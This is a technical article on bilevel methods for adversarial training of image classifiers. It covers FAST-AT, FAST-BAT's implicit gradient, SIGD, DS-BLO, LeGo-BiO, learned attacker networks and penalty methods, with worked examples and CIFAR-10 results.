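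The experimental results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that their method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training, and trained more stably, for networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a common layer that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch). PGD training still performed better for networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. One possible reason is that a step can be useful without lowering the loss. For a convex loss, a small enough step against a subgradient brings the weights closer to the minimum even when the loss rises, which is why subgradient methods with shrinking steps converge. Neural network losses aren't convex, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them, but the convex case still makes a step that fails to lower the loss weaker evidence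 against PGD training than it first appears.

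## How is a classifier trained through the attacker's response under a fixed budget?

Zhang and colleagues built FAST-BAT (fast bi-level adversarial training) on their bilevel formulation in 2022. It keeps a fixed maximum-norm budget but simplifies the attack enough that the perturbation and its derivative with respect to the weights both have short formulas. Training can then use the implicit term as well as the direct one. FAST-BAT grew out of FAST-AT, a less compute-intensive procedure that Wong, Rice and Kolter published in 2020.

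### FAST-AT and the sign of the gradient

FAST-AT trains on perturbations from a single PGD step. For each image it draws a random starting perturbation $\delta_0$ from the allowed box, takes one signed step and clips the result:

$$\delta = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta, x+\delta_0, y)\big).$$

It then updates the weights as usual at $x+\delta$. A typical step size is $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$, so with a budget of 8/255, every colour value moves by ten levels before clipping. Except in pixels close to black or white, about five eighths of the values start within ten levels of the limit they move towards, so they end at that limit.

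One step from a random point generally falls short of the inner maximum, so it is not obvious what problem FAST-AT solves. Zhang and colleagues answer that it solves a bilevel problem with a simplified lower level:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\delta\in\mathcal{C}}\; (\delta-z)^\top \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2,$$

with $z=\delta_0$, $\lambda = 1/\alpha$ and $\ell_{\text{atk}} = -\ell_{\text{tr}}$. The first term rewards movement in the signed direction, and the second charges for the distance from $z$, the linearisation point. Completing the square turns the objective, up to a constant, into

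$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big\|\delta - \Big(z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z)\Big)\Big\|_2^2.$$

The solution is therefore the allowed perturbation nearest to the point in the inner brackets, which is exactly the FAST-AT step.

The sign also removes the implicit term. Because the sign function is constant almost everywhere and $z$ does not depend on the weights, $d\delta^*/d\theta = 0$, leaving only the direct term in the gradient. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues state as a theorem that FAST-BAT with sign-based linearisation reduces to FAST-AT.

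The paper treats the zero derivative as an approximation because neither the sign nor the projection is differentiable everywhere. The zero derivative is exact at almost any given choice of weights, but it misses the jumps in the training loss when a sign flips. Averaging over random starts can turn many such jumps into a slope. For example, a function that equals 1 when $\theta$ exceeds a random number between 0 and 1, and 0 otherwise, has zero derivative wherever the derivative exists, but its average is $\theta$, which has slope 1. The average loss in FAST-AT can likewise have a slope that the gradient FAST-AT computes omits. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that the update reliably lowers the upper-level objective, and they consider strong convergence guarantees unlikely as long as the method uses the sign.

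FAST-AT also solves a different bilevel problem, in which the attacker minimises the ordinary linear approximation $(\delta-z)^\top\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z)$ with no penalty but with a second limit that keeps each entry of $\delta$ within $\alpha$ of the same entry of $z$. Each entry with a nonzero slope then moves as far as the two limits allow, which gives the same step. The sign therefore need not be part of the attacker's objective, because it also arises when the maximum norm limits the length of the step.

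### Replacing the sign with the gradient

FAST-BAT uses the gradient itself, as in a first-order Taylor expansion. Its lower-level objective is

$$g(\theta,\delta) = (\delta-z)^\top \nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\delta-z\|_2^2,$$

and the same algebra gives the minimiser over the allowed set:

$$\delta^*(\theta) = \Pi_{\mathcal{C}}\Big(z - \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,z)\Big).$$

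How far each colour value moves now depends on the size of its gradient entry, or slope, and therefore on the weights. For a budget of 8/255, Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda = 255/5000$, so each value moves by 5,000 times its slope on the 0–255 scale. A slope of 0.0004 moves it two levels. A slope of 0.003 would move it fifteen, but the budget allows a total change of at most eight. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, every value with a nonzero slope ends at one of the budget's limits, and the result again depends only on the signs of the slopes.

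### The implicit gradient from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

Without limits, the gradient of the objective is zero at its minimum, and differentiating that equation gives the implicit gradient. With limits, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions take its place. As before, $B_0$ and $b_0$ contain only the active constraints. With $\mu^*$ for their multipliers, since $\lambda$ now denotes the penalty, the conditions are

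$$\nabla_\delta\, g(\theta,\delta^*) + B_0^\top\mu^* = 0, \qquad B_0\,\delta^* = b_0.$$

Because $g$ curves upwards in every direction, the attacker has exactly one best perturbation. The implicit gradient follows in two steps:

1. Differentiate both equations with respect to $\theta$, assuming that the same limits stay active. Let $H = \nabla^2_{\delta\delta}\,g$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives in the perturbation, and let $M = \nabla^2_{\delta\theta}\,g$ hold the mixed derivatives, with one row for each colour value and one column for each weight. Then

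$$H\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} + M + B_0^\top\frac{d\mu^*}{d\theta} = 0, \qquad B_0\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = 0.$$

2. Solve the first equation for $d\delta^*/d\theta$ and use the second to eliminate $d\mu^*/d\theta$:

$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}M + H^{-1}B_0^\top\big(B_0H^{-1}B_0^\top\big)^{-1}B_0H^{-1}M.$$

The first term is the attacker's response if there were no limits. The second cancels any movement through an active limit.

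Inverting $H$ for every image would be expensive, so Zhang and colleagues set $H = \lambda I$. Each row of $B_0$ selects a single colour value, up to sign, so $B_0B_0^\top = I$ and the formula reduces to

$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\,D\,\nabla^2_{\delta\theta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta^*), \qquad D = I - B_0^\top B_0.$$

The matrix $D$ is a diagonal mask, with a 1 for each colour value strictly inside its range and a 0 for each value at a limit.

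In the objective $g$ as Zhang and colleagues define it, the gradient of $\ell_{\text{atk}}$ is fixed at $z$, so $g$ is quadratic in $\delta$ and its Hessian is exactly $\lambda I$. They nevertheless call $H=\lambda I$ the "Hessian-free" assumption, writing the Hessian as $\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}} + \lambda I$ and dropping the first term. That term would appear if the attacker instead minimised the original $\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta)$ plus the penalty, without linearising.

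The mixed derivative in their formula also belongs to that other problem, because they evaluate it at $\delta^*$, whereas for $g$ itself it should be evaluated at $z$. Applying the chain rule to the closed-form solution confirms this, since clipping keeps the derivative of a value inside its range and sets the derivative to zero for a value outside it. Zhang and colleagues reject the chain rule because the projection is not smooth everywhere, but their own derivation fails at the same points, where a value exactly equals its limit before clipping. In their later tutorial, they differentiate through a single unclipped gradient step and evaluate the mixed derivative at the starting point. FAST-BAT therefore takes its perturbation from the linearised attack but estimates the response with a formula that better fits the original attack.

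### One training step

Inserting the implicit gradient into the full weight gradient gives the FAST-BAT update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha_1\nabla_\theta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta_t,\delta^*) + \frac{\alpha_2}{\lambda}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta_t,\delta^*)\,D\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta_t,\delta^*).$$

The part with learning rate $\alpha_1$ is the ordinary update on perturbed images. The part with $\alpha_2$ accounts for the attacker's response. For a batch of 128 images, one training step goes as follows:

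1. Choose a linearisation point $z$ for each image. By default, this is the result of one gradient step on the perturbation, without the sign.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack objective at $z$, move by $1/\lambda$ times its negative, and clip. This gives $\delta^*$.
3. Record in $D$ which colour values ended strictly inside their ranges.
4. Compute the training loss at $x+\delta^*$ and its gradients with respect to both the weights and the perturbation.
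5. Multiply the perturbation gradient by $D$ and call the result $v$. Holding $v$ and $\delta^*$ constant, differentiate the single number $v^\top\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta^*)$ with respect to the weights. This gives the second-order product without ever storing the matrix of mixed derivatives.
6. Update the weights and discard the perturbations.

Three made-up colour values show how steps 2 and 3 work with a budget of eight levels and $\lambda = 255/5000$. All perturbations are in levels.

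| Original level | Perturbation at $z$ | Slope of training loss | Before clipping | After clipping | Entry in $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +1 | +0.0004 | +3 | +3 | 1 |
| 120 | +1 | +0.0030 | +16 | +8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.0010 | −5 | 0 | 0 |

Only the first value contributes to the implicit term, because the second has changed by the full amount the budget allows and the third is black and can't get darker.

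Zhang and colleagues tried four linearisation points: uniform random noise, a random corner of the box, one signed gradient step and one unsigned gradient step. They adopted the unsigned step because it gave the best robust accuracy. This choice makes the linearisation point $z$ depend on the weights, but the formula treats $z$ as constant. The perturbation is in effect the result of two unsigned steps, and the implicit term covers only the second.

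The bilevel gradient would require $\alpha_2=\alpha_1$, but Zhang and colleagues depart further from it by setting $\alpha_2/\lambda = 0.1\alpha_1$. With $\lambda = 255/5000$, $\alpha_2$ is about 0.5% of $\alpha_1$, so the update includes only that fraction of the implicit term their formula gives. They justify the separate rate as a way to control the error from multiplying two noisy derivatives. This is a reasonable practical choice, but the resulting update is mostly the ordinary one with a small correction.

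### Why the implicit term survives

An exact worst-case attack under a fixed budget leaves no implicit term, but the attack in FAST-BAT is not exact. When $\ell_{\text{atk}}=-\ell_{\text{tr}}$, a value strictly inside its range satisfies

$$\frac{\partial\ell_{\text{tr}}}{\partial\delta_i}(\theta,z) = \lambda(\delta_i^*-z_i).$$

This balances the penalty against the slope at $z$, not the slope at $\delta^*$, where the loss may still be rising.

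The one-weight classifier has loss $\log(1+e^{-w(1+\delta)})$, and with a budget of 0.25 the true worst perturbation is −0.25 for any positive weight. If the attacker instead linearises at $z=0$ with $\lambda=2$, the loss at $w=1$ has slope −0.269 in $\delta$, so the perturbation is −0.134, which is within the budget. At that perturbation, the slope is −0.296, and the perturbation changes with the weight at a rate of −0.036. The implicit term is the product of these two values, +0.0107, while the direct term is −0.256. The published formula evaluates the mixed derivative at $\delta^*$, which gives +0.0171, an overestimate of 60% in this case. With $\lambda=1$, the step would be −0.269, so the perturbation would be clipped to −0.25 and the implicit term would be zero.

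The $\alpha_2$ part also has a simple interpretation when $\ell_{\text{atk}}=-\ell_{\text{tr}}$. If $\delta^*$ and $D$ stay fixed during the update, the whole FAST-BAT step is an ordinary gradient step, with learning rate $\alpha_1$, on

$$\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*) + \frac{\alpha_2}{2\lambda\alpha_1}\,\big\|D\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta^*)\big\|_2^2.$$

With the published learning rates, the coefficient in front of the norm is 0.05, so the correction penalises the network's sensitivity to colour values that haven't reached their limits. Zhang and colleagues correctly stress that their formulation of FAST-BAT needs no explicit robustness regulariser, but the update still contains one. The penalty also makes sense in terms of the game, because an attacker who moves in proportion to the gradient does less damage when the gradient is small.

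However, a small gradient at one point does not rule out a high loss elsewhere in the box. The bilevel objective measures the loss under the simplified attack, so a low value does not guarantee a low loss throughout the box, as a small inner maximum would. The only way to check whether training has made the network robust is to test it with stronger attacks.

### Testing the Hessian-free step

To test whether omitting the Hessian hurts performance, Zhang and colleagues trained a second version of FAST-BAT that uses the general formula with $H=\nabla^2_{\delta\delta}\,\ell_{\text{atk}}+\lambda I$. They trained PreActResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the same budget as in training. At a budget of 8/255, the Hessian-free version reached 79.97% standard and 48.83% robust accuracy, compared with 79.62% and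 49.13% with the Hessian. Each pass through the training data took 61.4 seconds without the Hessian and 82.6 seconds with it.

They argue that the Hessian should be close to zero because networks with ReLU units have piecewise linear decision boundaries. This is only partly convincing, since the loss can curve even where the network's scores are linear. In the one-weight classifier, the score is linear in $\delta$, yet at $w=1$ and $\delta=0$ the loss has a second derivative of 0.197. The experiments are better support. They include two smooth activation functions, Softplus and Swish, for which the argument about piecewise linearity does not apply at all:

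| Activation | Budget | Standard, no Hessian | Standard, with Hessian | Robust, no Hessian | Robust, with Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 8/255 | 79.97% | 79.62% | 48.83% | 49.13% |
| ReLU | 16/255 | 68.16% | 67.82% | 27.69% | 27.82% |
| Softplus | 8/255 | 79.48% | 79.59% | 49.67% | 49.74% |
| Softplus | 16/255 | 68.57% | 68.63% | 25.59% | 25.54% |
| Swish | 8/255 | 73.89% | 73.93% | 45.90% | 45.97% |
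| Swish | 16/255 | 62.59% | 62.49% | 23.81% | 23.99% |

No pair differs by more than 0.35 percentage points, so the extra computation has almost no benefit. The Hessian affects training only through the implicit term, which the choice of $\alpha_2$ makes very small, so even a sizeable error in the Hessian might barely change the final accuracy. The small differences therefore don't show that the Hessian is close to zero.

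### What the convergence result assumes

Zhang and colleagues also prove that FAST-BAT converges, under assumptions about the gradients it computes from small batches. Let $\bar F(\theta)$ be the average training loss over all $N$ images after the attacker's response. The proof assumes that $\bar F$ is smooth, meaning that its gradient can't change faster than some fixed multiple of the change in the weights. It also assumes that a gradient from a batch of $b$ images has the expected value

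$$\nabla\bar F(\theta) + \beta(b),$$

where $\beta(b)$ is a bias that vanishes when the batch contains the whole training set. A further assumption limits the variance of the batch gradient through a constant $\sigma^2$. After $T$ updates with learning rate $\alpha$, the result is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\bar F(\theta_t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{4\,[\bar F(\theta_0)-\bar F_{\min}]}{\alpha T} + 4\|\beta(b)\|^2 + 4\alpha\sigma^2.$$

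With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the first and last terms shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but more training does not reduce the middle term. The bound therefore guarantees that the average squared gradient goes to zero at this rate only if the squared bias also shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Otherwise, it guarantees only that the gradient becomes small up to an error set by the bias.

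Zhang and colleagues say the main difficulty in the analysis is the product of two derivatives from the same batch. This product alone need not cause bias in adversarial training. Each image has its own perturbation, so if an image's loss doesn't depend on the other images, averaging the exact gradients over a random batch gives an unbiased estimate. Batch normalisation makes each image's loss depend on the others, because it computes its statistics from the whole batch.

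The gap between the proof and the implemented method is harder to close. The proof uses the full bilevel gradient with a single learning rate, whereas the implemented method shrinks the implicit term by a factor of about 200 at 8/255, evaluates the mixed derivative at $\delta^*$, and ignores the response of $z$. The theorem needs $\beta(b)$ to vanish as the batch grows, but these errors do not. If they count as bias, the middle term of the bound remains and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence to a stationary point.

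Smoothness is also a strong assumption, because $\bar F$ can have a kink where a colour value reaches its limit. *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* (2021) likewise attributes the non-smoothness of the adversarial loss to the constraints on the perturbation. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) avoids the problem by turning the limits into a penalty within the attack objective, which makes the attacker's response differentiable under mild conditions. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2025) keeps the limits and adds random perturbations that make the upper-level objective differentiable with probability one. Its convergence proof makes no direct assumptions about how the lower-level solution responds to the weights.

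## How else can the two levels be solved?

The training loss can have a kink where a colour value reaches or leaves its limit, and FAST-BAT assumes that training never lands on one. Other methods smooth out the kinks or don't use the derivative of the attacker's best response.

### Kinks in the attacker's response

Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues (2023), in *Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, give an example with one variable at each level:

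$$\min_{0\le\theta\le 1}\;\theta+\delta^*(\theta),\qquad \delta^*(\theta)=\arg\min_{\sqrt{0.6}\,\le\,\delta\,\le\,1}(\delta^2-\theta^2)^2.$$

For every $\theta$, the attack objective is smooth and has a single minimum, at $\delta=\theta$. The attacker can't set $\delta$ below $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.775$, so $\delta^*(\theta)=\max(\theta,\sqrt{0.6})$. The upper-level objective has slope 1 below $\theta=\sqrt{0.6}$ and slope 2 above it, and this kink comes entirely from the limit on $\delta$.

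When the one-weight classifier's attacker has both the penalty $2\delta^2$ and the budget of 0.25, the training loss has a kink at weight 1 where its slope drops, unlike the kink in the example of Khanduri and colleagues, where the slope rises. Some convergence proofs allow only kinks where the slope rises.

Both kinks occur where a value sits exactly at its limit but would stay there even if the limit were removed, so the active constraint has a multiplier of zero. If every active constraint has a positive multiplier, a condition called strict complementarity, small changes in the weights leave the same constraints active, and the response is differentiable.

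### Adding noise to the attack objective

Khanduri and colleagues obtain strict complementarity by adding a random linear term $q^\top\delta$ to the attack objective. They call their method SIGD, for smoothed implicit gradient descent. In the one-weight example the attacker now minimises

$$w(1+\delta)+2\delta^2+q\delta,$$

so the perturbation is $-(w+q)/4$ until the budget stops it at $w=1-q$. The kink still exists, but at a random place. For any weight chosen before drawing $q$ from a continuous distribution, the probability that the kink falls exactly there is zero.

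The noise changes the problem only slightly if the attack objective is strongly convex. If its curvature is at least $\mu$ in every direction and the gradient of the training loss has norm at most $L$, the noise shifts the best perturbation by at most $\|q\|/\mu$ and changes the training loss by at most $L\|q\|/\mu$. In the example, $\mu=4$, so noise of norm 0.1 shifts the perturbation by at most 0.025.

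SIGD draws $q$ once and keeps it throughout training. Khanduri and colleagues show that, with probability one, the weights then never land on a kink, provided that the kinks are countable and move continuously with $q$. But the gradient can still jump when a step crosses a kink, and the usual convergence proofs for gradient descent assume there are no such jumps. The deterministic version of SIGD therefore chooses each step length by a line search. It is guaranteed only that any limit point is stationary, with no bound on how long convergence takes.

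The stochastic version has a proven convergence rate if the training loss is weakly convex, meaning that adding some multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ makes it convex. The loss in the one-weight example is not weakly convex, because its slope drops suddenly. The slope of a convex function never falls, and adding a quadratic cannot cancel a sudden drop because a quadratic's slope is continuous. So when the attacker has a cost and a budget, the theorem may not cover even a classifier with one weight.

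DS-BLO, the method in *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, draws a new $q$ at every update, so it minimises the average loss over the noise. If $q$ is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, then at $w=1$ the attacker is free to respond in half the draws and held at the limit in the other half. The average slope there is about midway between the slopes on either side of the original kink, and it changes gradually as the weight goes from 0.9 to 1.1. With less noise, the same change happens over a shorter interval, so the gradient can still vary very quickly.

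A second source of randomness deals with this. One update goes as follows:

1. Move from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ against a running average of past gradients, with a cap on the length of the step.
2. Pick a random point on the line between $\theta_t$ and $\theta_{t+1}$.
3. Draw a new $q$, solve the attack at that point, and compute the full gradient there, including the implicit term.
4. Mix this gradient into the running average.

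The random point helps because a function's change along a line segment equals the segment's length times the average slope along it, even if the slope changes abruptly. The gradient at a uniformly random point on the segment therefore predicts the change correctly on average, while the gradient at the starting point may give the slope on only one side of a kink.

The guarantee concerns what optimisers call Goldstein stationarity. The weights are $(\tau,r)$-Goldstein stationary if some weighted average of the gradients within distance $r$ of them has length at most $\tau$. DS-BLO reaches such weights, on average over its updates, in

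$$\tilde{O}(\tau^{-4}r^{-1})$$

updates, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. Halving $\tau$ multiplies the bound by 16 and halving $r$ doubles it, but the number of weights does not enter the rate. This kind of stationarity is weaker than it may sound. Near the top of a roof-shaped kink, the gradients on the two sides can cancel, so a point next to a local maximum can qualify.

*First-Order Methods for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (2024) avoids second derivatives of the attack objective, but its bound of $\tilde{O}(d\,r^{-1}\tau^{-3})$ gradient evaluations grows linearly with the number of weights $d$. According to the DS-BLO paper, a variant whose bound lacks this factor needs the exact multipliers of the attack problem, which are rarely available. That variant was also slower than SIGD and DS-BLO on random quadratic test problems, probably because it calls a general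 convex solver.

The guarantee for DS-BLO applies to the problem with noise. The paper also extends it to the original problem, but the assumptions for that step contradict each other. They require a bounded set of perturbations and a constraint matrix with linearly independent rows. If the rows are independent, a perturbation can keep moving away from every limit at once, so the set is unbounded. An ordinary budget, with an upper and a lower limit on each colour value, fails the independence condition. However, the limits active at any one point are always independent, and that weaker condition may be enough for the proof.

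### Why the attack needs a penalty

SIGD and DS-BLO both assume a strongly convex attack objective. The min-max attack objective, $-\ell_{\text{tr}}$, curves downwards wherever the loss curves upwards. For the one-weight classifier, the second derivative of $-\ell_{\text{tr}}$ in $\delta$ can be as low as $-w^2/4$. Adding a penalty $\lambda\delta^2$ raises this derivative by $2\lambda$, so $\lambda$ must exceed $w^2/8$ to guarantee strong convexity. This threshold is 0.125 at $w=1$ and 0.5 at $w=2$, so a penalty that is large enough at the start of training can become too small as the weights grow.

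ReLU networks have a worse problem. Where the slope of the loss jumps up, the slope of $-\ell_{\text{tr}}$ jumps down, so no quadratic penalty can make the objective convex. FAST-BAT linearises the loss first, which makes the penalised objective strongly convex for any network, but the guarantee then covers only the attack on the linearised loss.

Khanduri and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training is harder than the problems their theory covers, because its attack objective need not be strongly convex. Their experiments use $-\ell_{\text{tr}}+\lambda\|\delta\|^2$ as the attack objective and otherwise follow the implementation of Zhang and colleagues.

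Even with strong convexity, the attack must be accurate enough to identify which constraints are active, because the implicit gradient formula depends on them. Under strict complementarity, projected gradient descent identifies them in finitely many steps, but it takes longer when an active constraint's multiplier is close to zero. In practice, the noise rules out a multiplier of exactly zero, but the multiplier can still be very small.

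### Estimating the response from perturbations alone

Qiu and colleagues' method, LeGo-BiO, uses only the perturbation $\bar\delta(\theta)$ that the attacker returns for given weights, so it suits an attacker that is a simulator, an external service or a network trained by someone else.

To estimate how the perturbation depends on weight $j$, LeGo-BiO starts from the previous weights $\theta_{t-1}$ and changes only that weight, to its current value. Call the resulting weights $\tilde\theta^{\,j}$ and the difference $s_j=\theta_{t-1,j}-\theta_{t,j}$. The estimated gradient for weight $j$ is

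$$\frac{\partial\ell_{\text{tr}}}{\partial\theta_j}+\left(\frac{\bar\delta(\theta_{t-1})-\bar\delta(\tilde\theta^{\,j})}{s_j}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{tr}},$$

with both derivatives of the loss taken at $\tilde\theta^{\,j}$ and its perturbation. The fraction is a finite difference, and the product estimates the implicit term. Changing all the weights at once would take only two attacks, but would show their combined effect and not the separate effect of each weight. One could also apply finite differences to the whole training loss, but that would throw away the exact gradients that the defender already has.

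One sweep over $d$ weights needs $d+1$ attacks. Qiu and colleagues use a PreActResNet-18 with 11,172,170 weights in their CIFAR-10 experiment, so a sweep needs 11,172,171 attacks to update the weights once. If attacking a batch took a hundredth of a second, a sweep would take 31 hours. With batches of 128 images, one pass through the 50,000 training images would need 391 sweeps and take more than 16 months.

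Qiu and colleagues don't explain in the appendix how the experiment avoided this computation. They give the number of weights, the batch size, the learning-rate schedule and the hardware, an NVIDIA H200 GPU. They also write that full sweeps are best suited to problems of moderate dimension, and suggest querying a few randomly chosen weights in large networks, but leave this to future work. The results are hard to treat as evidence for the paper's algorithm without knowing which procedure produced them.

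The experiment is also an odd test of the method, because its attacker maximises the same cross-entropy that the classifier minimises, under a fixed budget of 10/255. By Danskin's theorem, the implicit term is then zero if the attack is exact. Any nonzero value that the finite differences give comes from errors in the attack or in the estimate.

Those errors could be large. If PGD uses signed steps, the finite difference is zero unless a sign flips. With steps of 2/255, one flip can change a colour value by 4/255, or about 0.016. Dividing that by a weight change of 0.0001 gives an apparent sensitivity of 157. The two attacks must also start from the same random point, or their difference will mainly reflect the different starting points.

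The convergence proof rules out such jumps by assuming that the derivative of $\bar\delta$ is bounded and changes gradually. It also assumes that there is a single best perturbation and that the distance to it is bounded in terms of the attack gradient. The proof doesn't require convexity, but it does require the attack gradient to be zero at the best perturbation, which is generally false when a limit is active. Under these assumptions, the average squared gradient after $T$ sweeps is of order $1/T$, plus a term proportional to $d$ times the average squared error of the attack. That error must shrink geometrically for the $1/T$ rate to hold overall.

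LeGo-BiO is better suited to problems with few upper-level variables. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues learn weights for two groups of language-model training data, so a sweep takes three queries.

### A network that produces the perturbation

The attacker that Jiang and colleagues trained alongside the classifier is a convolutional network. Its parameters $\phi$ carry over from one batch to the next and can capture patterns common to many images. One training step of the main version works like this:

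1. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the unaltered image.
2. Feed the image and this gradient to the attacker network, which outputs a perturbation.
3. Compute the loss on the altered image, then update $\phi$ to raise it and $\theta$ to lower it.

The attacker has a convolutional layer with 64 channels, three residual blocks with 128, 256 and 128 channels, and a final convolutional layer that returns three colour channels. A tanh function scaled by $\epsilon$ keeps every value within the budget. Tanh also levels off gradually, which removes the kink at the limit.

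Jiang and colleagues tested three attackers. One sees only the image, one sees the image and the gradient, and one applies the gradient-based network twice, with a new gradient for the second application. The classifier was a 34-layer wide residual network, and the budget was 0.031, or about 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results were:

| Attacker in training | Standard accuracy | Robust, 20-step PGD | Robust, 100-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
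|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | not given | 1,311 |
| Network, image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | not given | 294 |
| Network, one gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 618 |
| Network, two gradients | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 805 |

Training against an attacker that sees only the image gives the classifier almost no robustness to PGD. The attacker seems to need the gradient, probably because it contains information about how the current classifier can be fooled.

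Jiang and colleagues took the PGD accuracies in this table from earlier work, so differences in training may explain part of the gain. The comparison is fairer on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, because they trained the PGD baseline themselves. It reached 62.68% standard accuracy and 22.06% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD. Training with the two-gradient attacker gave 60.95% and 29.75%, a gain of 7.69 points in robust accuracy for a loss of 1.73 points in standard accuracy.

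None of these tests used AutoAttack, and PGD alone appears to have been too weak. With a smaller one-gradient attacker, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 53.02% under 20-step PGD but 42.72% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, another gradient-based method. Another variant, in which the attacker changes the image's internal features and training also alters the labels, reached 79.20% under 100-step PGD. That is higher than the leading AutoAttack scores on RobustBench for almost the same budget, so it is more likely that PGD failed than that the classifier was this robust.

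A classifier and an attacker network trained in alternating steps can circle around a solution. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this behavior for inexact attacks with the problem $\min_x\max_y xy$, whose solution is $(0,0)$. If each side follows its own gradient from $(1,0)$, the pair moves at right angles to the line back to the solution and circles around it. Jiang and colleagues present this as a weakness of earlier methods, but their own method has no convergence guarantee.

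The learned attacker has since become a case for other methods to handle. Qiu and colleagues list a learned generator among the attackers whose objective a defender may be unable to see, and LeGo-BiO addresses that situation.

### Unrolling the attack

Differentiating through the steps of the attack is known as unrolling. For an attack with unsigned steps,

$$\delta^{k+1}=\Pi_{\mathcal C}\big(\delta^k-\alpha\nabla_\delta\,\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta^k)\big),$$

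the derivative follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{d\delta^{k+1}}{d\theta}=D_k\left[(I-\alpha H_k)\frac{d\delta^k}{d\theta}-\alpha M_k\right].$$

Here $H_k$ contains the second derivatives of the attack objective in the perturbation, $M_k$ contains the mixed derivatives, and $D_k$ sets the response to zero for every value that the projection clips. The usual implementation stores every step's intermediate results and works backwards through them, so memory use grows with the number of attack steps.

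Unrolling doesn't require a convex attack objective. It gives the exact gradient of the loss after the chosen number of attack steps, wherever those steps are differentiable. But the classifier can lower this loss by weakening this attack, for example by flattening the gradients it follows, without becoming robust to other attacks.

### Penalties and non-convex attacks

A penalty method turns the two levels into one problem by charging for any perturbation that is not the attacker's best:

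$$\min_{\theta,\;\delta\in\mathcal C}\;\ell_{\text{tr}}(\theta,\delta)+\gamma\Big[\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta)-\min_{\delta'\in\mathcal C}\ell_{\text{atk}}(\theta,\delta')\Big].$$

The bracketed term is zero when $\delta$ is optimal for the attacker and positive otherwise. A large $\gamma$ largely prevents the learner from choosing a perturbation that suits the classifier. Computing the gradient takes only first derivatives, but the method has to keep two perturbations for each image.

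The one-weight classifier with the cost $2\delta^2$ and no budget shows how this recovers the implicit term. To keep the algebra short, let the training loss be $-w(1+\delta)$, whose correct optimum is still $w=2$. The attacker's best perturbation is $\delta'=-w/4$, while the penalised problem gives $\delta=-w/4+w/(4\gamma)$. The penalty contributes $\gamma(\delta-\delta')=w/4$ to the weight gradient, which is the implicit term. The perturbation is still slightly wrong, so the optimal weight becomes $4\gamma/(2\gamma-1)$, which is 4 for $\gamma=1$, 2.11 for $\gamma=10$ and 2.01 for $\gamma=100$. A larger penalty reduces the error but makes the objective steeper and usually requires smaller steps.

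In *A Single-Loop First-Order Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues use penalties for attacks with linear constraints and prove that the values and derivatives of the penalized problem stay close to those of the original. They still assume a strongly convex lower level. Penalty-based bilevel gradient descent, described in the 2023 tutorial by Zhang and colleagues, replaces that assumption with the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Under this condition, the attack gradient can be small only where the attack objective is close to its global minimum. An attack on a neural network violates the condition if the loss has separate peaks of different heights, because the gradient can be zero at every peak, including the lower ones.

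*Perturbed Gradient Descent via Convex Quadratic Approximation for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization* drops this condition too. It requires only that the attack gradient be zero. At each step, its method makes the smallest change to the ordinary update that moves this gradient towards zero. The method needs at most on the order of $\tau^{-3}$ steps to satisfy the optimality conditions of the new problem to within $\tau$, or $\tau^{-3/2}$ under an additional regularity condition.

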